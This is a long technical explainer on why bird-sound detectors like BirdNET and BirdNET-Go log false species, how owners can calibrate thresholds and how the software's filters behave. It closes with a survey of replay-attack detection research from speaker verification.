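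Most detections can be right even when most of the species are wrong. Suppose a log has 1,000 detections. Of these, 700 correctly identify ten species that live in the park, 270 are other sounds mislabeled as one of those ten, and 30 name 12 species that never called. Then 70% of the detections are right, but 12 of the 22 species on the list are wrong. MeteoWeb explains the Turin and Florence results the same way, noting that BirdNET reported many of the wrong species only a few times.

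An unconfirmed species may still live in the city. The listeners could only establish that none of the clips they checked contained it.

### Which sounds caused the errors

In about seven in ten errors in the Italian recordings, the detector mistook one species for another. Human sounds such as voices, traffic, engines and sirens caused about one in five errors, and natural sounds such as wind and rain caused the remaining one in ten. An owner who tests a detector only with vacuum cleaners and squeaking doors therefore misses the most common kind of error. A fuller test would also include recordings of local birds, especially those that sound alike.

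BirdNET's strangest errors in Florence came from human sounds. It identified an ambulance siren as a red-throated loon, a water bird of northern Europe. It also identified an accelerating motorcycle as a white stork and shouting children as a Mediterranean gull. The researchers say this happened because the noises resemble the birds' calls in the spectrogram.

The sounds suggest what those resemblances might be. A siren's pitch glides up and down, with fainter overtones above it, so on a spectrogram it appears as a stack of curved lines, much like a loon's wail. Children's shouts and gulls' cries are both loud, short and rich in overtones. An engine makes a rapid series of pulses, as does a white stork clattering its bill. BirdNET also rescales every window, so it can't use the fact that an ambulance is far louder than a distant loon, as a person would.

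These explanations are plausible, but MeteoWeb reports no measurements of individual features. Someone could test the explanations by editing the sounds. If holding the siren's pitch steady sharply lowered the loon score, but removing the overtones hardly changed it, the pitch glide would be the likely cause.

A hobbyist's log contains some of the same mistakes. *The Joy of BirdNetPi* (2023) describes ten days with a BirdNET-Pi in a garden near two busy railway stations and between two schools. The equipment included a sound card that had cost about $2 and a desktop microphone from around 2002, taped outside a back window. The blogger accepted 30 species as real and found false detections of eight others:

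| Sound | Name in the log |
|---|---|
| Leaf blower | Barred owl |
| Emergency vehicles | Common loon |
| Police cars at 2:24 am | Eastern screech-owl |
| Children playing | Black-billed cuckoo, great black-backed gull, tundra swan |
| Engine on a bicycle | Turkey vulture |
| Dog | Trumpeter swan |

All eight species live in North America, so a range filter might accept them in a North American garden. The blogger gives no error rate, and the post may not mention every mistake. However, detectors also reported sirens as loons in Florence and in josefdlange's forum complaint, which suggests that this confusion isn't limited to one microphone or street.

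BirdNET V2.4 has labels for sirens, engines and dogs, but it scores each label separately. "Siren" and "loon" can therefore both pass the threshold in the same window of audio, unless the software uses the siren label to reject that window.

### How rare errors fill a species list

A detector that analyzes 28,800 windows a day and makes an error in one out of every 10,000 will produce about three false detections a day, or just over 1,000 a year. If the errors are independent, about one day in 18 will have none.

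The effect of false detections on precision depends on which species the detector assigns them to. Suppose blackbirds sing in 1,000 windows a day and the detector reports them all. Three false blackbird detections would lower its precision for blackbirds only to 99.7%, but three false golden eagle detections, with no correct ones, would make its precision for golden eagles zero.

This may explain much of the difference between species in the Italian study. BirdNET was almost always right about blackbirds, blackcaps, great tits and nightingales, and never right about golden eagles or nutcrackers. Any reported species that never called in the parks would have a precision of zero, however well BirdNET recognises it. MeteoWeb suggests that BirdNET may have had more training recordings of common species, which could also contribute. Using recordings of real eagles would be a fairer test of how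 well BirdNET recognises them.

The number of recordings also matters. More than 4,000 ten-minute recordings contain at least 800,000 windows. Suppose that 100 species on BirdNET's list don't occur in the parks, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being falsely detected in any window. Each species then has a 55% chance of being detected at least once, so BirdNET would report about 55 of the 100 from only about 80 false detections in total.

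Saeed and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. They started with about 3,000 detections of 40 species, then added false detections with names drawn at random from a pool of 100 species. Adding 2% false detections raised the average number of reported species from 40 to 67, and adding 5% raised it to 85. At 30%, all 100 species appeared.

The 2% result means 60 false detections. If each has a 1% chance of being labelled as a particular absent species, the chance that none of them is labelled that way is 0.99^60, or 55%. Each of the 60 absent species therefore has a 45% chance of appearing, which adds about 27 species to the original 40. A real list would probably grow more slowly, because real errors tend to repeat certain names, as when detectors mistake sirens for loons.

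A longer survey doesn't solve the problem. The number of real species levels off once the detector has recorded most of those in the area, but the detector keeps reporting new false ones, so a list of every species ever logged eventually becomes less accurate as it grows.

### Tawny owls at a zoo

A higher threshold removes many false detections, but some wrong or implausible identifications score too high to be filtered out this way. In July 2025, Saeed and colleagues placed three recorders at a zoo in Abu Dhabi, one in a caged enclosure, one by the hippopotamus pool and one along a visitor walkway. They ran BirdNET V2.4 on about 67 hours of sound and kept bird detections that scored at least 0.5.

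With the range filter at its default threshold of 0.03, the log contained 466 tawny owl detections, 28% of all bird detections, with some scoring as high as 0.999. Tawny owls live in woodland in Europe and parts of Asia, and Saeed and colleagues consider wild ones implausible in Abu Dhabi in July. The species barely passed the filter, and a threshold of 0.05 would have excluded it.

Raising the filter's cut-off to 0.10 removed all the tawny owl detections, 42 great spotted woodpecker detections and nine detections of seven other species. At the hippopotamus pool, only 9 of 188 detections remained. The same change removed nothing from the Zimbabwean savanna recordings, where the most frequently reported species were expected residents, such as the green-backed camaroptera, a small warbler.

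However, the filter may have deleted correct identifications. Nobody had checked the detections by ear, and Saeed and colleagues write that the sounds could have come from captive owls, other captive animals or hippopotamuses. If a captive tawny owl called, BirdNET identified it correctly, and the stricter filter removed the detection because the owl wasn't wild. The filter removed a false positive if the sound came from a hippopotamus.

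Removing the owls is sensible in either case for a survey of wild birds, but judging the classifier depends on which case is true. The zoo resembles a penguin test with no record of whether the penguin video was playing. A list of the zoo's birds would help, and listening to a few dozen clips would probably settle the question.

The stricter filter also kept Eurasian wigeon, great bittern and tree pipit, which Saeed and colleagues didn't expect in Abu Dhabi in July. Raising the cut-off again, to 0.30, reduced the number of species reported on the walkway from 25 to 20. Without checking the clips, nobody can tell how many of the five species removed were mistakes.

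### When a classifier moves to a new place

Saeed and colleagues also trained a network to classify 24 kinds of birds and frogs from Puerto Rico, then ran it on 720 ten-second windows from the savanna site in Zimbabwe. None of the 24 lives there, so every answer the network gave had to be wrong.

They noted the network's highest score for each window. The median was 0.19 in Zimbabwe and 0.82 on Puerto Rican calls that the network hadn't seen in training. On the Puerto Rican calls, 83% of the highest scores were above 0.5, compared with only 0.1% in Zimbabwe, or about one window.

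This is how a classifier should respond to unfamiliar sounds, and it shows that networks aren't always overconfident. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the Zimbabwe scores are averages from five versions of the network, while each Puerto Rican score should have come from the one version that hadn't trained on that recording. Averaging lowers the highest score when the versions disagree. If each of five versions gives 0.6 to a different species and spreads the rest evenly, the highest average is 0.13.

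The Puerto Rican windows were also centred on known calls, while some of the savanna windows may have contained little except insect sounds. BirdNET has thousands of labels and uses a different scoring formula, so the result doesn't show that BirdNET would be equally conservative. If the tawny owl detections were false, they suggest that it sometimes isn't.

A detector can also struggle with the same species in a new place. Azziz and colleagues trained a small network to separate one-second clips of penguin calls from other sounds. Most of the penguin clips came from Xeno-canto, and a few of the training clips came from Ardley in Antarctica. The researchers then tested the network on gentoo penguins at Ardley Island and Yorke Bay in the Falkland Islands. They also fine-tuned it by continuing its training with a small amount of sound from each place.

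| Test site | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ardley Island, Antarctica | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| Yorke Bay, Falkland Islands | 67.8% | 88.6% |

Penguins called in just over half of the Falklands clips, so a program that labeled every clip "penguin" would have scored about 54%. The original network scored only 14 percentage points higher. Distance from Antarctica may not fully explain the small margin, because the Falklands clips also came from a different recorder. The Ardley Island clips and the Antarctic training recordings both came from AudioMoths.

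Fine-tuning the network on just 30 seconds of local sound produced most of the improvement gained from using about four or five minutes (30% of each set). The Falklands results continued to improve as the researchers added more sound.

Azziz and colleagues then ran both versions on 12 continuous hours of audio from Yorke Bay, a test closer to how a garden detector works. The original version flagged 4.3 minutes of penguin calls and missed 2.8, but it also flagged 14.8 minutes of other sounds, giving a precision of 23% and a recall of 61%. After fine-tuning, it flagged 5.4 minutes of calls and 7.9 of other sounds, which raised precision to 41% and recall to 76%.

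Precision was low partly because penguins called for only 7.1 of the 720 minutes. The original version gave false detections during 2% of the remaining time, which was still three times as long as all the calls it caught. A short test file that is half penguin calls can't reveal this problem.

BirdNET's performance also varies by region. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* checked its detections against experts' annotations of recordings from around the world. The study combined precision and recall at every threshold into one number, PR AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. BirdNET scored 0.16–0.23 in North America, Oceania and Europe, 0.13 in Central and South America, and 0.03–0.04 in Africa and Asia. PR AUC also falls when birds call less often, so the classifier may not account for all of the differences. Even so, an owner in Zimbabwe can expect more trouble than an owner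 in Germany.

*A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (Márquez-Rodríguez, Mohedano-Munoz and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from Doñana National Park, a large wetland in south-west Spain. Two ornithologists marked bird sounds in 461 minutes of recordings from nine AudioMoths and checked doubtful cases against bird counts made at the same places. Their 3,749 annotations let the team count the calls a classifier missed as well as the names it got wrong.

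Weighted precision, which averages precision across species and gives more weight to those with more annotated calls, was initially poor, at 0.18. The team then trained a separate network to find any bird sound and passed only those segments to the species classifiers, all of which performed better. The new method identified more calls correctly and missed fewer than BirdNET alone.

Finding bird sound first can keep wind and engine noise from reaching the species classifier. It helps less with the most common error in Turin and Florence, because a great tit's call passes this first step even if BirdNET then mistakes it for something else. The Doñana experts mainly annotated periods of high bird activity, such as the morning chorus, so the figures may not apply to quiet hours, when real calls are fewer and false detections make up more of the log.

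### Setting a threshold by listening

A detector's owner can't listen to every recording. Sethi and colleagues (2024) ran BirdNET on 152,376 hours of sound from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. Playing it all would take more than 17 years, so they listened to a sample of detections for each species in each dataset and used the results for calibration. Connor Wood and Stefan Kahl's guidelines on BirdNET scores describe how to turn such a sample into a threshold.

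The listener marks each clip right or wrong, ideally choosing clips from the whole range of scores. A statistical program then fits a logistic curve, which estimates the chance that a detection is right at any given score. Saeed and colleagues, who cite Wood and Kahl, write it as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × logit(c)))

Here c is the confidence score, and logit(c) is the natural logarithm of c / (1 − c). The program chooses β₀ and β₁ to fit the listener's answers. To find the score at which 90% of detections should be right, the owner solves the equation for c:

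logit(c) = (logit(0.9) − β₀) / β₁

Suppose the robin clips from a garden give β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1.2. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20, so logit(c) is (2.20 − 1) / 1.2, or 1.0. The threshold c is therefore 0.73. A robin detection that scores 0.5 has a 73% chance of being right. Detections above the threshold should be right more than 90% of the time on average, because 90% is the estimate at the threshold.

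The same calculation shows why a threshold may not work elsewhere. Suppose another garden has the same sounds that BirdNET mistakes for robins, but only a tenth as many robin calls. At every score, the odds that a detection is right fall to a tenth of what they were, which lowers β₀ by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The threshold for 90% rises from 0.73 to 0.95. This may be one reason why the best thresholds the Turin researchers calculated for 33 species differed between Turin and Florence.

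In *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of tropical wrens, researchers checked 450 detections for each of three species. Detections scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 were right 61% of the time, and those scoring above 0.5 were right 90.9% of the time. The 90% threshold was 0.603 for the buff-breasted wren but only 0.428 for the thrush-like wren. Using the higher threshold for both would have discarded many correct detections of the thrush-like wren.

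The method has also worked for the European robin. *Enhancing an Avian Sound Recognition Model's Detection Precision via Logistic Regression* reports that thresholds set this way raised precision by 26.1% in a Liverpool park, 17.7% in the Cairngorms and 17% in a Glasgow suburb. Those figures are for windows that don't overlap, but the gains were similar with a two-second overlap.

Confidence scores alone can't always separate right detections from wrong ones. In *Aggregated time series features*, Singer (2024) aimed for a precision of at least 90% for each of 61 species. Setting a separate score threshold for each species achieved this for 31% of them, while a single cautious threshold achieved it for 48%. The best method also considered when other detections of the same species occurred, and it reached the target for 70% of the species. An isolated detection is more suspicious than one in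 a long series, even if both have the same score.

Small samples also add uncertainty. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities*, a study from Nebraska, checked 60 random detections for each of 20 species. If 54 of the 60 were right, the sample's precision would be 90%, but the true precision could be from about 80% to 96%.

Owners who only want a list of species can do less work. Fairbairn and colleagues conclude from their Munich recordings that one fairly high threshold can give useful results if someone also checks the uncommon or infrequent species. The Turin and Florence results support that advice, because many of the false species appeared only a few times. An owner with 3,000 blackbird detections and two golden eagle detections learns more about which species are present by listening to the two eagle recordings than by checking more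 blackbirds.

### What listening to detections misses

Checking only logged detections measures precision but not recall, because the checker never hears the calls that the detector missed. A detector that correctly reported one robin a year and missed all the others would have a precision of 100%.

Raising the threshold can make the problem worse. In the wren study, 366 of the 1,048 correct detections in the sample scored between 0.1 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about a third of the correct detections. Calls that scored below 0.1 weren't in the sample. In *Optimizing BirdNET*, Pérez-Granados calls expert validation essential because BirdNET's performance varies so much between species and regions.

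To measure recall, someone has to listen to recordings chosen without using BirdNET's detections. The Nebraska researchers chose 50 two-minute recordings at random. This works well for common birds, but if a rare species calls in only two of the 50 and BirdNET finds it in one, the recall of 50% is based on just two recordings. Choosing recordings from the right season and time of day would provide more calls, but the result would apply only to those times.

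Listening can't expose playback either, because a good recording of a robin sounds like a live one. If someone in a Turin park had played a robin song on a phone near a recorder, the ornithologists would probably have marked the detection as correct. A larger sample or a higher threshold wouldn't prevent this mistake.

Information from outside the clip can help. Anyone who listened to Captain Bodgit's September clips would have heard swifts, but he could discount them because he knew he had a swift caller on his wall. The regular bird counts at Doñana could expose a similar mistake if a species appeared often in the recordings but never in the counts.

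The timing of detections is less reliable evidence. It helped Singer identify false detections, but a swift caller produces a long series of detections, just as a resident bird does.

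## What the software does to reject false detections

If BirdNET mistakes a siren for a loon, the software can still reject the detection before it reaches the owner's log, because loons don't live nearby, the name appeared only once, or a second classifier gave a different result. As of March 2026, BirdNET-Go's user guide lists the program's checks in a fixed order: location and season, confidence score, repetition, human voices, and dog barks.

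### Location and season

The range filter keeps a species only if the range model's estimate for that place and week reaches a cut-off, which is 0.03 by default in BirdNET. BirdNET-Go's guide gives a default of 0.01 and suggests 0.05 or 0.1 for owners who get too many false positives. With the default settings, a species with an estimate of 0.02 can therefore appear in BirdNET-Go's log, although BirdNET's own program would drop it. In February 2026, *feat: reduce false positive detections* (jeremyames-gmail, 2026) proposed raising BirdNET-Go's default to 0.03.

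A low estimate can mean that an area has few birdwatchers rather than few birds. According to the guide, eBird has little data for large parts of Africa and Asia, where the model relies on lists curated by experts. Estimates for owls may also be too low elsewhere, because most birdwatchers go out by day.

The filter can't distinguish a mistake from a real bird in an unusual place, so it also drops lost migrants, escaped parrots and zoo animals, perhaps including the tawny owls in Abu Dhabi. Owners can protect a species by adding it to an "always include" list, which sets that species' estimate to 1. A command called "range print" shows which species currently pass.

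BirdCAGE's alerts, described in *Detection Filters*, keep unlikely species instead of rejecting them. This retains real rarities, but someone has to check for false detections of species such as golden eagles.

BirdNET-Go automatically includes any species for which the owner has set up a custom action, such as a script that sends a message, even if the range filter would exclude it. jeremyames-gmail also reported a bug in which a threshold of 0 in that species' settings made the program accept every detection of it instead of using the general threshold. An owner who set up an alert for a rare bird could therefore have unintentionally disabled both the range filter and the score threshold for that bird.

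BirdNET-Go now offers a newer range model, BirdNET Geomodel v3.0, which covers 12,012 species according to Unraid. Classifiers that identify more species need a range model that covers those species too. Perch v2 covers 14,795 species, so at least 2,783 of them still have no range estimate in the new model. Unraid's entry includes no accuracy figures for Geomodel v3.0.

### Repeat confirmation

BirdNET-Go has an optional feature called Deep Detection, which logs a species only if it scores above the threshold in several windows. The first high score starts a waiting period, during which the program counts the windows where that species scores above the threshold. If there are enough, it logs one detection with the highest score from the period. Otherwise it discards them all.

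An older BirdNET-Go README gives the waiting period as 15 seconds. The newer default is 12 seconds, which is the length of a saved clip (15 seconds) minus the three seconds that the clip includes from before the detection. The minimum number of windows depends on the overlap:

minimum = (3 / step) × (waiting period / 15)

The step is the time between the starts of neighbouring windows, or 3 seconds minus the overlap. The program rounds the result and never goes below 1. For a 12-second period, this gives:

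| Overlap | Step | Windows in 12 seconds | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3 s | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 8 | 2 |
| 2.4 s | 0.6 s | 20 | 4 |
| 2.7 s | 0.3 s | 40 | 8 |
| 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 120 | 24 |

With no overlap, one detection is enough, so the feature has no effect. At the two-second overlap that *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* recommends, the software requires at least two detections. At the larger overlaps in the table, the species must score high in a fifth of the windows.

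At an overlap of 2.7 seconds, neighbouring windows share 90% of their sound, so they tend to produce the same mistake. A ten-second siren could therefore easily pass this filter, though a brief click that looks like a loon in only one position will probably be rejected. If errors in different windows were independent, the filter would remove nearly all of them. For example, if each window had a 1% chance of being mistakenly identified as a loon, the chance that at least seven of the next 39 windows would repeat a first mistake would be about 1 in 9 million.

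The guide claims that Deep Detection reduces false positives but gives no counts. The best support comes from Singer's results using the timing of detections, but his method was more elaborate than BirdNET-Go's rule, so his figures don't measure how well that rule works.

The rule can reject real birds that call only once. A call that lasts d seconds fits entirely inside about (3 − d) / step windows, but the rule requires 2.4 / step windows for a 12-second period. A single call therefore fits inside enough windows only if it lasts 0.6 seconds or less. At an overlap of 2.7 seconds, a two-second robin phrase fits inside three or four windows, fewer than the minimum of eight. The robin can still pass if it sings again or if BirdNET recognises parts of the phrase. If any half of the phrase were enough, about ten windows would count.

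Deep Detection also needs a faster computer. According to the guide, a Raspberry Pi 3B+ takes about half a second to process a window. At an overlap of 2.7 seconds, a new window starts every 0.3 seconds, so the 3B+ would fall behind. The guide recommends a Pi 4 or 5, and the standard installation script tests the computer's speed before choosing an overlap.

Owners should also be careful when comparing scores recorded at different overlap settings. The log shows the highest score from the waiting period, and the highest of 40 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. Increasing the overlap produces more scores, so the same robin can get a higher one even though BirdNET is no better at recognising it.

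### Thresholds that adapt to recent detections

BirdNET-Go can also lower the threshold for a species it has recently detected with high confidence. According to the guide, a score above 0.90 triggers the change. If the usual threshold is 0.8, it falls to 0.6 after one such detection, 0.4 after two and 0.2 after three. Each new high-confidence detection restarts a 24-hour timer, and the threshold returns to 0.8 when the timer runs out.

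This is reasonable because a clear detection is evidence that a robin is around, which makes the faint ones more believable. In the invented garden from the calibration example, a robin detection that scored 0.2 would have a 34% chance of being right. If robins sang ten times as often one morning and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to 84%.

This reasoning fails when the sound is a recording. If an owner plays a robin recording three times and it scores 0.93 each time, the threshold for robins drops to 0.2 for the next 24 hours. The number of live robins hasn't changed, so a detection at 0.2 still has only a 34% chance of being right. Loud sirens can lower the threshold for loons in the same way, and each false detection makes it easier for the next one to be logged.

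jeremyames-gmail proposed requiring two, four and six detections for the three reductions, and never going below 0.40, so that three lucky hits couldn't lower the threshold all the way. The guide contradicts itself on the current defaults. Its explanation of the feature says that it is on, with a minimum of 0.20, while its sample settings file has it off, with a minimum of 0.3. Owners should check their own settings before a test.

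### Dog barks and human voices

The dog-bark filter uses "dog", one of BirdNET's non-bird labels. If that label scores at least 0.8, BirdNET-Go ignores a list of species for the next 60 seconds. The guide's sample list contains the hooded crow and the Eurasian eagle-owl, which it calls a very common misidentification of barking. In the North American garden where a dog was misidentified as a trumpeter swan, the filter would have helped only if the owner had added that species to the list.

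The filter also discards detections of a real eagle-owl that calls while a dog is barking. If the dog barks every 50 seconds, the timer never runs out, and the filter blocks eagle-owl detections for as long as the barking continues.

The human-voice filter exists mainly to avoid storing conversations. It discards a bird detection of any species if BirdNET detects speech after the bird, so people talking on a terrace could keep nearby birds out of the log. The guide gives the speech cut-off as 0.05 in one place and 0.8 in another, and the lower figure would discard many more detections. Both filters are off in the sample settings file.

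BirdNET-Go's list of checks has no similar filter for sirens. The guide suggests adding "siren" to the "always exclude" list if it keeps appearing as a detection, but this hides only the siren label. A loon detection from the same sound can stay in the log.

### Agreement between two models

BirdNET-Go can run BirdNET and Perch v2 on the same sound, and by default the two models don't have to agree. According to Unraid, the program pools hits from different models to strengthen a detection, and an optional setting in the configuration file can require agreement. Without that setting, a second model can add species that BirdNET missed, but it can also add its own mistakes.

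Requiring two models to agree works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose sirens fill one window in 1,000, and each model independently mislabels half of those windows as loons. Each model then falsely detects a loon in one window in 2,000. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would make one in the same window only once in 4 million windows. But both make the mistake only during sirens, so they agree on a false loon in one window in 4,000, a thousand times as often.

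Agreement between classifiers also doesn't show whether the sound came from a live bird or a speaker, since two good classifiers should both identify a clear recording of a robin as a robin.

When both models must agree, the log can't include more of a species' calls than the weaker model recognises. If each model recognises 80% of a bird's calls and their misses are independent, only 64% of the calls will be recognised by both. A species on only one model's list can never pass. The models' scores are also on different scales. According to Ecosyste.ms, BirdNET-Go's guidance for owners who run Perch alone is to lower its threshold to 0.50.

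Hexeberg and colleagues tested a different way of combining models. They divided each model's scores by its average score for correct answers, then took a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on their own classifier and 45% on a retrained BirdNET. One model analyzed a single call cut out of the recording, and the other analyzed the full three seconds around it. On 943 test sounds from Singapore, the combination reached an F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.877 for the retrained BirdNET alone. Every test sound was a call from a bird species on the list, so the gain shows that the combination identifies species better, but this may not help it reject sirens.

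### Retraining on sounds that caused mistakes

Developers can teach a classifier to reject sounds that cause false detections by adding those sounds to its training data. Hexeberg and colleagues did this in two ways when they prepared their own classifier for long recordings from the Singapore Botanic Gardens.

They first trained a separate bird/non-bird filter on 5,174 bird sounds and 3,152 other sounds, mostly city noises from a public collection, with some underwater calls of marine mammals. Training penalized the filter more for accepting a noise as a bird than for rejecting a bird. This suits a detector that runs all day, but the filter will also reject some real birds, probably including those that sound most like machines.

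They then ran the classifier on continuous recordings, collected 1,893 non-bird sounds that had caused false positives, and trained it to put them in an extra "sink" class. Each bird class had about 50 training examples, so the sink class was about 38 times as large. They gave each sink example a weight of 3/38, which made the whole class count about three times as much as one bird class.

Their classifier uses a softmax, so a higher score for the sink class lowers the scores for the birds. Suppose a traffic noise gives raw outputs of 2 for a waterhen and 0 for an oriole. With only those two classes, the waterhen scores 0.88. Adding a sink class with an output of 4 lowers the waterhen's score to 0.12. BirdNET uses a sigmoid, which scores each class separately, so the traffic examples could help there only by training the network to give them a low waterhen score.

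With both additions in place, Hexeberg and colleagues checked 958 detections that had scored at least 0.7 in one day's recordings, and 732 were right, a precision of 76.4%. This probably overstates the software's precision, because the researchers had chosen types of call that were easy to verify and kept only those with sufficient precision, and the sink examples came from the same site. They give no results for the same recordings without the two additions, so it is unknown how much the additions helped.

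At a second site in the gardens, the classifier reported many white-breasted waterhens between midnight and dawn. Most of the detections the researchers checked were low-frequency traffic noise. A sink class built from noises at one site may therefore miss noises at another site nearby. Owners can add their own sound classes by training a custom BirdNET model, as Symes and colleagues explain, but someone has to collect and label the clips first.

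### A robin loop, a penguin and a siren

The table shows how each of these safeguards would handle three sounds in an English garden near the coast in January. The first is a clear recording of robin song on a loop. The second is a video of African penguins, which the classifier names correctly. The third is a siren that the classifier names as a red-throated loon, as BirdNET did in Florence. Red-throated loons spend the winter around the British coast. The results are for each safeguard on its own, and they are based on how the safeguards work rather than on a test.

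| Safeguard | Robin loop | Penguin video | Siren named as a loon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range filter | Passes | Stopped | Passes |
| Repeat confirmation | Passes, helped by the repeats | Passes if the calls continue | Passes if it lasts several seconds |
| Adaptive threshold | Easier to log after scores above 0.90 | Easier to log after scores above 0.90 | Easier to log after scores above 0.90 |
| Dog-bark filter | Passes | Passes | Passes |
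| Human-voice filter | Passes | Stopped if a narrator speaks | Stopped if people are talking |
| Agreement between models | Passes | Passes if both list the species | Depends on whether both make the mistake |
| Bird/non-bird filter | Passes | Passes | Probably stopped |
| Sink class | Passes | Passes | Stopped if its examples include similar sirens |

The robin loop passes every check because the name is right and the species is expected. None of the checks tests whether the plays are exact copies of each other. Repetition can also help the loop pass. At an overlap of 2.7 seconds, one two-second phrase fits inside only three or four windows, but three plays within the 12-second waiting period bring the total to about ten, above the minimum of eight. If the plays are 30 seconds apart, each has to pass by itself. A live robin gets the same advantage from repetition when it sings several phrases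 within the waiting period.

Only the range filter reliably rejects the penguin video, because it checks the species name. If the detector mistook the same sound for a local bird, the detection could still pass. The filter would also reject a live penguin at a zoo next door. The detector's owner could put African penguins on the "always include" list, but then the video would pass too.

The siren is the only one of the three that isn't a bird call, yet most of BirdNET-Go's checks let it through. In an inland garden in June, the range filter would probably stop it, because few birdwatchers would have reported red-throated loons there. On the coast in winter, the owner could set a threshold of 0.95 for that species alone, which would remove any siren or real loon that scores below 0.95.

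## Can a machine tell a loudspeaker from a live animal?

A clear robin recording played on a loop passes all of BirdNET-Go's checks because none of them tests for a loudspeaker. Engineers who protect voice-controlled systems have worked on such a test since at least 2017, because an impostor can play a recording of an authorized user. Their programs distinguish live from replayed speech very well with familiar equipment, but much less well with a new loudspeaker or room. No study on the preprint server arXiv appears to have tested this approach on birds. In two well-known cases of played-back birdsong, people discovered the playback in other ways.

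### Live and replayed voices

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for programs that protect speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice. The 2017 round dealt only with replay attacks, in which someone tries to pass off a recording as a live voice. Its test recordings came from 161 sessions. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) counts 62 combinations of room, loudspeaker and recorder in those sessions, while *t-DCF* (2018) counts 57. *t-DCF* also reports that the test contained 1,298 genuine clips and 12,008 replayed ones.

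A replay detector gives each clip a score, which is higher the more the clip resembles live speech, and accepts clips above a threshold. *Towards robust audio spoofing detection* (2019) defines the two possible error rates:

false acceptance rate = replayed clips above the threshold / all replayed clips

false rejection rate = live clips at or below the threshold / all live clips

Raising the threshold for accepting a clip as live makes the program accept fewer replays but reject more live clips. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of replays accepted equals the share of live clips rejected. Suppose a test has 100 live and 100 replayed clips. At a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts 4 replays and rejects 12 live clips. At 0.4, it accepts 8 replays and rejects 8 live clips, so the EER is 8%. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

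The challenge's standard program did poorly in conditions its designers hadn't prepared for. *Voice Spoofing Detection Corpus for Single and Multi-order Audio Replays* (2019) reports an EER of 12% on the 2017 development recordings, 30% on the final test and 48% on a separate collection of replayed speech, where guessing would give 50%. At 30%, the program would reject about 390 of the final test's 1,298 genuine clips and accept about 3,600 of its 12,008 replays.

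### Traces of a loudspeaker

A replayed voice has already passed through one microphone and a loudspeaker before it reaches the detector's microphone, while a live voice reaches it directly. *Domain-Incremental Learning for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection* (Neri, 2026) describes the traces this leaves.

The microphone that made the original recording and the loudspeaker that plays it each strengthen some pitches and weaken others. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played one sentence through two loudspeakers and recorded both with the same phone. The loudspeakers lost sound above 4 kHz in visibly different patterns. A loudspeaker can also add sound. If it distorts a pure 3 kHz whistle, weaker tones appear at 6 and 9 kHz.

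A recording may be missing some frequencies before it reaches the loudspeaker. A file sampled at 16 kHz holds nothing above 8 kHz, so any higher overtones of the voice are lost. The microphone that picks up the playback also picks up background noise above 8 kHz, which can hide the gap.

A recording also contains echoes from the place where it was made, and playing it back adds echoes from the new place. Suppose the recording room returns one echo after 20 milliseconds at half strength, and the playback room returns one after 30 milliseconds at 0.4 strength. A live click in the playback room arrives at 0 and 30 milliseconds, while a recorded click played there arrives at 0, 20, 30 and 50 milliseconds. The last arrival, at 0.2 of the original strength, is an echo of an echo. A single room with three reflecting surfaces could produce the same pattern, so the pattern suggests a recording but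 doesn't prove it.

Several microphones provide more clues. According to Neri, a loudspeaker usually stands closer to the device than a person would, spreads its sound unevenly, and plays sound that already contains an echo. This changes the differences in loudness and arrival time between microphones, and the balance of direct and echoed sound.

### New rooms and new loudspeakers

In *EchoFake* (2025), Zhang, Huang and Ren tested programs on unfamiliar playback. For training, they played speech on a laptop and a tablet and recorded it on two phones, in two rooms and at two distances, which makes 16 combinations. They tested the programs on the same combinations and on four new ones, with other loudspeakers and recorders in a larger room. The programs had to sort clips into four classes: human speech, replayed human speech, synthetic speech and replayed synthetic speech.

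He and colleagues later built another program for the same task and also ran both on a different collection. The table gives the F1 score for replayed human speech, the class most like a recording of a real bird.

| Test recordings | Best program in *EchoFake* | ReplayFactor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar equipment and rooms | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New equipment and a new room | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| A different collection | 0.08 | 0.38 |

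These figures overstate the problem for anyone who only wants to detect loudspeakers. A program that labels replayed human speech as replayed synthetic speech has recognised the playback, but the error still lowers its F1. The new test recordings also had new voices and speech synthesisers, so the equipment and room may not explain the whole drop.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler, more informative test in which the only answers were "genuine" and "fake". The best program accepted 0.2% of replayed human voices as genuine under familiar conditions and 32% under new ones. Its overall equal error rate (EER) under new conditions was only 11.9%, because it averages results for replayed human speech with those for two kinds of synthetic speech that were much easier to catch.

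ReplayFactor lowered the overall EER to 3.05%. The three kinds of fake were equally common in the test, so even if every accepted fake was a replayed human voice, the program accepted only about 9% of those voices. He and colleagues achieved part of the improvement by adding a detailed description of each clip's spectrum to a general speech network. Without that description, the EER was 8.11%. However, the F1 for replayed human speech barely changed, so the description probably helped mainly with the synthetic voices.

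A program trained on only a few loudspeakers can succeed by learning their peculiarities. If every replayed clip in the training data came from the same laptop and tablet, the program can tell replayed clips from live animals by how those two devices colour the sound, without learning what all loudspeakers have in common.

Training on more varied recordings should help. He and colleagues played synthetic Chinese speech through nine loudspeakers and recorded it with eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses, producing about 185,000 clips. After training on some of these, their program correctly classified 97% of replayed clips from unfamiliar speech synthesisers but only 83% of those from unfamiliar devices.

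Software simulation provides variety with fewer resources, and the ASVspoof organisers used it for the 2019 replay recordings. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2021 test recordings as simulated too, but *Audio compression-assisted feature extraction for voice replay attack detection* (2023), which uses them, states that they come from real rooms.

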